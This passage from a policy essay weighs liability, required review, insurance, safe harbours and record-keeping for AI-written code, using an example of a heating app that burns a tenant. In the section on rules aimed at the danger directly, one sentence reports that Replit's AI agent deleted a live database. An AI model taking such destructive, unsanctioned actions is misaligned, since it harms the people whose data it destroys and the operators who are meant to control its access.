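Volume is one reason to treat AI-written code separately. The law has always left most software unregulated, which was easier to justify when a small firm could release only as much code as its staff could write by hand. The heating firm now releases four times as much, and amateurs who could not write software before can put an application online in a week.

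Another reason for special rules is that nobody may have read AI-written code. A law limited to that code would focus on the software most likely to have gone unread.

The strongest reason for special rules is that one model, unlike one programmer, may well write code for a thousand firms and repeat the same errors across them. If an attacker finds a missing access check in one firm's app, the same attack is worth trying on the others.

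Supporters could add that laws often use rough categories. Many countries put extra limits on new drivers, even though many of them drive better than some experienced drivers. On this view, a rule for AI-written code could be worth having even if it doesn't suit every program.

### The case against

Special rules for AI-written code would need a way to identify it, but code doesn't show who wrote it. Suppose a developer writes the first line of a function that sets a limit for radiators, and an AI agent completes it. The developer changes the limit from 80 to 50, and a month later a different agent rewrites the function to run faster but keeps the 50. Nobody can sensibly call the result either human-written or AI-written. If a law covered files in which AI wrote at least half of the lines, firms would argue about how to count them, and a developer could move a file below the threshold by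 reformatting it.

Detection tools do not reliably distinguish AI-written code from human-written code. A 2024 study by Pan and colleagues, *Assessing AI Detectors in Identifying AI-Generated Code*, tested five of them on Python code and found that they performed poorly. Short, correct pieces of code tend to look alike whoever wrote them, whereas prose can make the same point in many ways. This also makes code hard to watermark, because a model has few free choices in which to hide the faint statistical pattern that serves as a watermark.

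Even a much better detector would be a poor basis for penalties. Suppose AI wrote 270 of 1,000 changes, about the share that developers reported to DX, and the detector catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the human-written ones. It would flag 216 AI-written changes and 73 human-written ones, so about a quarter of its flags would be wrong, and it would miss 54 AI-written changes.

Without a reliable way to detect AI-written code, the rule would depend on firms disclosing it, and would penalize those that did. If the heating firm has to pay for a €2,500 review whenever it admits to using an agent, a competitor that hides its use saves that money. The Linux kernel developers had trouble getting contributors to disclose AI use even when disclosure took almost no effort.

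A special rule could also delay security fixes, since AI agents write these as well as new features. A firm that has to arrange an extra review for each AI-written fix may leave a known vulnerability open for longer.

The tenant's burned arm is another reason to doubt special rules. The radiator would have been just as hot if a programmer had typed the 80. Lawmakers would need a reason to protect the tenant from an agent's mistake but not from the same mistake by a programmer. The field studies do not provide one, since they did not find that agents' work has more defects in general.

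### Rules that aim at the danger directly

Most of the case for special rules is about unread code, which firms can also copy from the internet or buy from a contractor. A rule requiring independent checks on any code that controls equipment or holds personal data would cover unread code from every source. The table compares possible triggers for such a duty.

| Stricter duties apply if | How an inspector would find out | Main weakness |
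|---|---|---|
| AI wrote any of the code | From the firm's own records | Covers most new software and rewards concealment |
| AI wrote more than half | From the records and a counting rule | Lines change hands, and firms can manipulate the count |
| Nobody independent has checked the code | From records of tests and reviews | Firms may stretch the meaning of "independent" |
| The software controls equipment or holds personal data | By using the software | Misses harm from other kinds of software |

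The last trigger is the easiest to verify and the hardest to avoid, because a firm cannot hide from its customers that its app controls their radiators. It also solves part of the volume problem, since amateurs who publish thousands of harmless games would have no extra obligations, though those who collect home addresses would.

General rules burden firms that haven't changed how they work. A company that has carefully written payroll software by hand for twenty years would have to document its checks because other companies changed their methods. This is a fair complaint, though such a company probably tests its software already, so the extra work would mainly be keeping the results.

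Replit's AI agent deleted a live database, but a person with the same permissions could do the same. A duty to get a second approval for such commands would stop both, so agents' access to live systems does not seem to need a special rule.

Repeated errors are the exception because they come from the model. They justify duties on model developers and tool providers, but not stricter duties for every deployer, except perhaps a duty to know which code a faulty model wrote.

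### Labels and records

A middle course would keep the main duties the same for everyone and only require firms to label AI-written code or keep a record of it. How well that works depends on what the information is for.

A public label such as "contains AI-generated code" would soon be on nearly every product. It would not help the landlord company choose between two heating apps, because it would not show whether anyone had checked the temperature limit. It might also mislead buyers if they took a missing label as a sign of care.

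Internal records are more useful. Manufacturers put batch numbers on goods so that they can recall a faulty batch without recalling everything, and the Cyber Resilience Act already requires a batch number or similar identifier on products. Suppose researchers discover that one version of a model regularly leaves out access checks. If the heating app has 100,000 lines, reading all of them at 400 lines an hour would take 250 hours. If the records show that this version wrote 6,000 lines in the parts that handle tenants' data, the firm can read those in 15 hours.

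For that purpose, a record needs the name and version of the model, the date, the instruction, and the checks that the change passed. The coding tool should create it automatically, because the kernel's experience suggests that people forget to add tags by hand or see no point in it. Providers could build this into their tools with little extra work, since agents already keep session records. The firm would have to protect the records, which may contain customers' data or trade secrets.

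Such records would be incomplete, because a developer can paste code from a chatbot into a file without recording where it came from, and later edits blur the line between AI-written and human-written code. These gaps would matter a great deal if the records were used to decide who had to pay for a review, but they matter less for a recall, where finding most of the affected code is still much better than finding none.

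Firms may also resist keeping the records because a claimant's lawyer can ask for them after an accident. A voluntary scheme would therefore put firms that keep records at a disadvantage, so lawmakers would have to require firms to keep them for a fixed period, at least for software that controls equipment or holds personal data.

The EU could also ask manufacturers to state, in the final reports they now submit after security incidents, which model, if any, wrote the faulty code and how the firm had checked it. Manufacturers already have to investigate the cause. If regulators also had an estimate of how much of the code in use was written by AI, they would begin to learn whether AI-written code causes more than its share of serious security incidents. The reports cover only security, so they would still miss harms such as burns from a badly chosen temperature.

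## Choosing between liability and required review, or combining them

In 1984 Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, published the standard account of when liability works better or worse than safety regulation. The working paper behind it, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), compares the two on four points: whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm can pay for it, whether that party will be sued, and what each system costs to run. Shavell thought societies had mostly chosen sensibly, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and directly regulating serious hazards to health and the environment.

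### The four factors applied to deployers

A business usually knows more about its own product than an agency does, which favours liability. The heating firm knows its radiators and its tenants, even if nobody there has read the agent's code. But someone who has studied many apps knows more than any single firm about the mistakes that one model repeats in thousands of them. A regulator is therefore well placed to require a test for missing access checks, but not to choose the right temperature for every boiler and oven.

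Liability influences a firm only to the extent that the firm has something to lose. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) calls this problem particularly acute for AI legal services, because the providers are often early-stage companies with little money. The problem also applies to many firms that build software with agents, and even more to an amateur who built an application in eight days.

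Liability also depends on victims suing. The tenant with the burned arm knows what happened, but a tenant whose address leaked may not, and even one who knows may not find a lawsuit worthwhile. Suppose the leak costs each of 2,000 tenants €100, or €200,000 in total, and a lawsuit costs €3,000. Nobody sues, although a €2,000 check would have prevented the whole loss. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives a similar example. Courts could compensate for missing lawsuits by raising damages. If only one victim in five sues, the firm would pay that victim five times the harm they suffered. But larger damages don't add any deterrence for a firm that cannot pay the ordinary ones.

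The last factor is cost. A review duty costs money at every release, while lawsuits cost money only after something has gone wrong. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that running the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

The burns in the heating example cost €30,000 a year on average, and handling the claims would add at least as much, for a total of at least €60,000. If a reviewer costs €60 an hour, reading all 40,000 lines a month costs €72,000 a year. A reviewer who finds half of the defects might prevent half of the burns and save €30,000. Reading only the sensitive tenth of the code costs €7,200 a year and saves about €22,500 if it catches three of the eight serious defects. These sums leave out harms other than burns, but they show that the choice depends heavily on how much code the law covers.

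| | Case A: neighbours' bills | Case B: burned tenant | Case C: wiped records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the danger best | Someone who has studied many such apps | The firm | The firm |
| Can the firm pay? | One tenant, but perhaps not thousands | Perhaps not without insurance | Perhaps, up to the cap in its contract |
| Will the victim sue? | Rarely | Probably | Probably, if the contract leaves enough to win |
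| Which is cheaper to run | A rule, since one test settles the matter | A rule for the temperature limit, liability for rarer faults | Liability |

The factors favour a rule in case A and the courts in case C, where one business deals with another and knows whom to blame. In case B, the firm knows the most about the danger but may be unable to pay for the harm. When the factors conflict like this, there is reason to use both methods. Shavell (1984) argues in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that combining them is generally better than using either alone, because regulators know too little to set the right level of care and the chance of escaping payment weakens liability.

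### A firm with too little to lose

Suppose a firm with $200,000 releases software that has a 1% chance of causing a $5 million loss. The expected harm is $50,000, and a $10,000 precaution would remove the risk, so a firm that skipped it would be negligent under Hand's test. But the firm can lose only the $200,000 it has, which makes its own expected loss $2,000. It therefore saves an expected $8,000 by skipping the precaution. If the accident happens, the victims recover at most 4% of their losses.

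Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Switching from negligence to strict liability or adding punitive damages would not change its decision, because it already stands to lose everything it owns. The firm would take the precaution only if it had more than $1 million at stake, since 1% of $1 million is $10,000.

An opposing effect slightly lowers the real cost of precautions for a nearly bankrupt firm. Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that victims cannot later take money the firm has already spent on safety. Here the effect lowers the cost by 1% of $10,000, or $100, which is too little to make the firm take the precaution.

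The table compares ways to change its mind. It assumes that insurers charge exactly the loss they expect.

| Situation | Cost with the precaution | Expected cost without it | Does the firm take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $10,000 | $2,000 | No |
| The law requires $2 million in assets | $10,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
| Compulsory insurance for $5 million, and the insurer checks for the precaution | $10,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
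| The same insurance, but the insurer cannot check | $60,000 | $50,000 | No |
| A rule requires the precaution, with a $40,000 fine and a one in four chance of inspection | $10,000 | $12,000 | Yes |

A minimum-asset rule is simple, but it would close most small software firms, including those whose products do far more good than harm. The rule backed by a fine works on a poor firm because the firm can afford the fine and regulators can impose it before an accident happens. But it depends on inspections. If inspectors visited one firm in ten, the expected cost of skipping the precaution would fall to $6,000, and the firm would skip it.

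Shavell also mentions vicarious liability, which makes one party liable for accidents caused by another party it has some control over. For the heating app, the liable party could be the landlord company. If it had to pay for burns when the firm could not, it would ask for the firm's test results before buying the app. But a landlord with thirty flats may not understand the results and may also have little money.

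### Compulsory insurance

Insurance replaces a rare loss that a firm could not pay with regular premiums it can afford. A judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy insurance, since it would be paying to protect money it does not have, so the law has to require coverage.

Trout cites evidence from polluting industries that firms do behave this way and that compulsory cover can help. In a 2019 study, the economist Judson Boomhower examined a new requirement that oil and gas producers in Texas hold bonds or insurance against environmental damage. About 6% of producers left the business immediately. They were mostly small and more likely to have poor environmental records, and environmental results improved sharply afterwards. Oil wells are easier to inspect than programs, though, and the state already knew who owned the wells.

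If the insurer cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one, as in the fourth row of the table, it charges both the same, and the firm no longer risks even its own $200,000. A software insurer would therefore need evidence of care. It could run its own access tests, plant faults to see whether the firm's checks catch them, and refuse firms that fail. It could also make the firm pay the first part of any loss. But critics whom Trout describes found that some insurers underpriced risks to win customers, and that others encouraged box-ticking or helped customers hide information.

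Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not pay for this article. He expects insurers to reduce harm most in catastrophes that hit outsiders. When the victims are a company's own customers, the fear of losing them already encourages some care. He would therefore require only the leading AI developers to buy insurance, and only against catastrophes, such as a coding agent putting a bug into a core technology platform and causing widespread shutdowns.

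The argument is somewhat stronger for ordinary deployers than Trout's general rule suggests, because the person hurt often did not choose the product. For example, a tenant might be burned because of a heating app that the landlord company bought.

A law requiring insurance would have to address the growing number of policies that exclude harm from generative AI. If insurers may keep the exclusion, firms will buy compulsory cover that pays nothing in case B. If the law bans the exclusion and no insurer will sell at an affordable price, the requirement will in effect ban small software makers. A duty to cover bodily injury up to $1 million would be easier to meet. In the example above, that would be enough to make the firm take the precaution, provided the insurer could check that it had.

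Insurers may also sue when victims do not. An insurer that has compensated a customer can take over the customer's claim against whoever caused the loss (subrogation). Woods's *Software Liability and Insurance* considers how this could work for software. Because insurers see many similar losses, they could bring evidence that no single victim has. In case C, the landlord company's insurer could pay for the wiped records and then pursue the heating firm, although any cap on liability in the landlord company's contract with the firm would still apply.

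### Safe harbours

In March 2023 the Biden administration published a National Cybersecurity Strategy that proposed making software companies liable for insecure products, which would have required Congress to pass a law. The administration also wanted a safe harbour to protect companies from liability if they followed specified practices. Techdirt's *Move Over, Software Developers* quotes its promise to base the safe harbour on existing good practice, such as NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, and to update it as tools changed.

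The safe harbour protects careful firms from a jury's hindsight, because a firm that has done everything on a published list can defend itself quickly. *Standards of Care and Safe Harbors in Software Liability* (Bambauer and Teplinsky, 2024) starts from the premise that software will never be perfect, so the law has to say how much care is enough.

Ohio already has a safe harbour for data breaches. Its 2018 law gives a defence to businesses that keep and follow a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. Choi (2025), in *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, doubts that such frameworks can serve this purpose. They are lists of good practices rather than tests that a program passes or fails, and Choi cites the complaint that courts have "great difficulty" using them to decide whether a company's security was reasonable.

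In January 2024, Dempsey, who works on cyber policy at Stanford, proposed a way around this in *Standards for Software Liability*. He thinks every existing branch of law runs into the same question of how buggy is too buggy. For the worst flaws, he would look at the product and hold a company liable for releasing software with flaws from a defined list, drawn from sources such as the common weaknesses that the non-profit MITRE tracks for the US government. This list would be the floor, and a company could escape liability for flaws not on the list by showing that it had followed a secure process. Regulators would base the floor on flaws that attackers routinely exploit, as Livesay (2024) reported in *Stanford's Dempsey calls for mix of legislation and standards*.

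Schneier (2024), in *On Software Liabilities*, sorts software flaws under this scheme into three groups: easy ones the company should have fixed, hard ones nobody could reasonably expect it to find, and those in between, which courts would judge. He compares software to food. No restaurant can remove every risk of poisoning, but the law still holds restaurants responsible for some of it.

MITRE's list includes missing authorisation, so the floor would cover case A. The tenants would only have to show that the page let one of them read another's bill, which is a big advantage over a rule about process. The floor would not cover cases B and C, since no list of security weaknesses includes a radiator limit of 80 degrees or a script that deletes records too early.

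Even some flaws on the list are hard to avoid. According to a critical article in Lawfare, nine of MITRE's 25 most dangerous weaknesses are design mistakes, which usually arise when developers leave out a control over particular data or operations. A firm may know that access checks are often missing without knowing which of its 300 pages lacks one. A floor is fairest where a cheap test can find the flaw, as on the bills page.

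The process half of the proposal has more ways to fail. Companies may comply only on paper, which Kemper also expects under the Cyber Resilience Act. Following good practices may also not be enough. *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (Hamin, Brackett and Herr, 2024), a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, notes that Microsoft promotes secure development and has still had severe incidents because of flawed design.

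The list of protected practices can also lag behind the tools. For example, a 2027 law might protect firms whose staff read every line of code at no more than 400 lines an hour. If an automatic check two years later found twice as many defects for a hundredth of the price, a firm that switched to it would lose its protection, so careful firms would keep paying for the reading. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by protecting firms that meet a result, such as finding a set share of planted faults, and by giving each listed practice an expiry date.

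Nobody knows well enough which practices a safe harbour should list, either. According to an article in Just Security, scientific evidence on which security measures work is lacking, which lets interested parties steer the debate. Of the 123 publications on software liability that Hamin and colleagues examined, only one explicitly discussed auditing code or testing it by simulated attack as part of a legal scheme. Lawmakers would find almost nothing in that literature about how to include human review of AI-written code in a safe harbour.

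The strongest objection to a safe harbour is that it would leave the tenant with the medical bills if the heating firm followed the whole list and the radiator still burned them. EU countries could not adopt such a rule for injuries that the Product Liability Directive covers, because the directive forbids national laws that exclude this liability. A narrower safe harbour could shield compliant firms only from punitive damages and fines, which would reward good practice without reducing victims' compensation for their injuries.

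### Breach of a safety rule as proof of carelessness

The law can also do the opposite of a safe harbour and help the victims of companies that break the rules. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man driving a buggy after dark without the lights that New York law required died in a collision with a car. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that leaving off the lights without an excuse was "negligence in itself". American courts still often treat the breach of a safety law this way, if the law aimed to prevent that kind of harm to that kind of person. The claimant must also show that the breach caused the harm.

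For AI-written code, this would remove much of the argument about what a reasonable firm does. Suppose a law required every application that holds personal data to pass a test in which one user requests another's records. The tenants in case A would only need to show that the firm never ran the test and that the test would have exposed the flaw, and they could show both without an expert on coding agents.

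What a review law requires affects whether breaking it helps prove carelessness. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a chiropractor had treated a patient without a licence and allegedly paralysed her. New York's highest court held that the missing licence did not itself prove careless treatment. A law that required a licensed person to review code could have the same problem. The heating firm might break it by using an unlicensed reviewer who had read every line carefully, and the breach would do little to explain why the radiator was too hot. Lawmakers who want a breach to count in court should therefore require particular tests or results instead of job titles.

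This device has a drawback for firms, because meeting its minimum standard usually counts in their favour but does not rule out liability. One proposal in Lawfare would therefore add both devices to the ordinary duty of care, with automatic immunity for defined best practices and automatic liability for terrible ones. Judges and juries would decide only the cases in between. The scheme is attractive if there are few such cases, but the tools change every few months, so much of what firms do with agents would probably fall into this middle group.

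### Review duties only for dangerous uses

Suppose 100 firms each release a product (all figures here are invented). Ten of the products could seriously hurt people. A review costs $2,500 and would prevent $10,000 of expected harm for each of those ten, but only $100 for each of the other 90. An automatic test costs $100 and prevents half the harm that a review would, and a review done after the test can still prevent the other half. Four of the ten firms with dangerous products have too little money for liability to influence them.

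| Policy | Harm prevented | Cost of checks | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $60,000 | $15,000 | $45,000 |
| Review required of all 100 | $109,000 | $250,000 | –$141,000 |
| Test required of all 100 | $54,500 | $10,000 | $44,500 |
| Test required of all 100, plus liability | $84,500 | $25,000 | $59,500 |
| Review required of the ten dangerous firms | $100,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 |
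| The same, but the regulator overlooks four of the ten | $60,000 | $15,000 | $45,000 |

Requiring review only for dangerous firms works best if the regulator can identify all of them. If it misses four, the requirement does no better than liability alone. Combining liability with a cheap test for every firm comes second, and it does not require the regulator to identify the dangerous ones. The test covers firms that cannot pay damages, and the threat of a lawsuit leads the richer dangerous firms to buy the review as well.

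The table leaves out legal costs, which would reduce the benefit of both policies that use liability. It also treats danger as fixed, although an update can turn a harmless bills app into one that controls radiators. The firm has a reason not to notice such a change, so liability remains useful even with a good list of dangerous uses.

### The American debate since 2023

The 2023 strategy revived an argument that dates back to at least 1967, the year of the earliest publication in the survey by Hamin and colleagues. Of the survey's 123 publications, 97 discussed product liability for software and 95 discussed negligence, but only seven favoured both. Neither approach became dominant over time. The writers' goals also differed. Compensating victims was an explicit aim in 56 publications, and giving companies a reason to improve security was an explicit aim in 41.

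Those goals call for different laws. If the main goal is compensation, a safe harbour is hard to defend because it leaves some victims with nothing. If the main goal is better security, it matters less who receives the money, and regulators can act before anyone is hurt.

Supporters of liability argue that guidance alone has failed. According to *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software* (2025), good standards for secure coding have existed for years, but nobody enforces them, and firms often skip them deliberately to save money and release sooner. In 2023, for example, criminals used a flaw in MOVEit, Progress Software's file-transfer program, to steal data on more than 40 million people. Dark Reading's *Software Security* reported in 2024 that the company had so far avoided liability for its customers' losses and planned to claim on its $15 million cyber insurance policy, although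 victims were suing it. The flaw was an SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a program's input. Programmers have known how to prevent it for decades, so any minimum standard should cover it.

Opponents replied that the government would be telling people how to write code, as Techdirt put it, and that the cost of lawsuits would discourage investment. One contributor to a Lawfare series considered tort liability the wrong way to improve security and preferred to make companies open about their development process, building on a 2021 executive order. In January 2026, the budget office dropped the declarations that suppliers had signed as a result of that order. Hamin and colleagues also question whether a company should answer equally for a break-in by ordinary criminals and one by a foreign state. That objection does not apply to a burned tenant or wiped records,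 since nobody attacked the heating app.

The idea has lost its official support. President Trump published a new cyber strategy on 6 March 2026. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), it departs from several parts of the 2023 strategy, including the shift of liability towards developers. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), reports that the new strategy promises to avoid a "costly checklist" and to streamline regulation. CFO Dive quotes its promise to "address liability", which appears in a sentence about reducing burdens on business and so probably means protecting companies from lawsuits rather than exposing them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) noted that the promised action plan had not come out with the strategy, so Congress had few details to judge.

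### Small firms, hobbyists and open-source authors

Required review costs about as much for a product with few users as for one with many. If the checks cost €10,000 a year, the heating firm pays €2 for each of its 5,000 flats. A competitor with 200 flats pays €50 for each, out of the €60 a year it charges per flat. Required review can therefore drive out small competitors even when their software is no worse.

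Lawmakers often respond by exempting small businesses, and Hamin and colleagues list size among the possible limits on software liability. But small firms are the ones that cannot pay for the harm they cause, so an exemption removes the rule where liability is weakest. Hamin and colleagues suggest that some software, such as a program for a water treatment plant, might carry liability regardless of the seller's size. Regulators could also make compliance cheaper by publishing free tests for common dangers. Companies that host AI-built applications could run these tests for all their users at once.

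Hosting companies matter most when the developer is a hobbyist. Suppose a volunteer uses an agent to build a free website for a swimming club, and the site exposes the children's home addresses. The volunteer has no insurance and little money, may not know what an access check is, and will never read a regulation, so neither the threat of a lawsuit nor a review duty will change what they do. A host could prevent the leak by refusing to publish a site with an open database.

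There is wide agreement that volunteers who publish open-source code should not be liable for it. Only nine of the publications in the Atlantic Council survey discussed making them liable, and none supported it. Hamin and colleagues also oppose it, arguing that hobbyists would stop sharing code and company employees would hesitate to send security fixes to projects they did not own. A program may also have hundreds of contributors, so a court would struggle to choose a defendant. Hamin and colleagues would instead require companies that sell products to use open-source code responsibly, which would also encourage those companies to improve the code.

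One contributor to the Lawfare series argues against completely exempting free software from liability. That argument is strongest for a large company that releases a free program to win customers for its paid services, since the company can afford to take care and profits from the release. When a free library is part of a paid app, though, the European directive makes the app's seller liable, which is usually better because the seller chose the library and receives the money.

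### Liability in other industries

Liability has driven some products off the market. In the 1980s, American makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggled to find affordable insurance because nobody could predict what courts would award, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). Several companies stopped making childhood vaccines. In 1986 Congress set up a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, to compensate children injured by vaccines. The fund pays without requiring proof of fault, and it kept manufacturers in the market. It works because vaccines are few and similar. A fund for all AI-written software would have to value harms as different as burns and lost invoices.

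Small aircraft are a closer parallel, because their makers keep facing claims over old products. American makers shipped about 17,800 aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Manufacturers blamed lawsuits, though fuel prices, recession and a large stock of used aircraft also reduced sales. In 1994 Congress barred most claims over small aircraft more than 18 years old, and Cessna, which had stopped making piston-engined aircraft in 1986, resumed production.

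The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that individual aircraft became less likely to have an accident after passing that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care once they could no longer sue the maker. This is good evidence that liability can weaken users' caution. It applies to a business customer that decides whether to keep backups, but hardly to a tenant who has no control over the app and does not know that the radiator is dangerous.

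In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that safety regulation and the fear of losing customers already do much to make widely sold products safe, so liability may add little safety at a high legal cost. The argument is weaker for a small firm's app, because few people would hear about a single burn it caused and most software faces no safety regulator. It is stronger for the best-known software companies, whose failures make the news.

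Liability does not always slow innovation. In a study Trout cites, Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) found that moderate liability costs were associated with more research spending by American manufacturers, and very high costs with less. Companies facing some claims apparently invested in safer designs, while those facing too many cut back. Nobody has measured where that turning point lies for software.

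The most encouraging example comes from medicine. In the mid-1980s American anaesthetists faced high malpractice premiums, and their professional society began to study insurers' files on closed claims. Many of the worst injuries had happened because nobody noticed in time that a patient was not getting enough oxygen. In 1986 the society adopted standards for monitoring patients during anaesthesia, and deaths and premiums fell in the following years. New monitoring devices were coming into use anyway, so the study of claims does not explain all of the improvement.

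The anaesthetists needed many similar claims that recorded what had gone wrong. Insurers could collect similar records for software, without a new law, by asking on their claim forms which model wrote the faulty code and how the firm had checked it.
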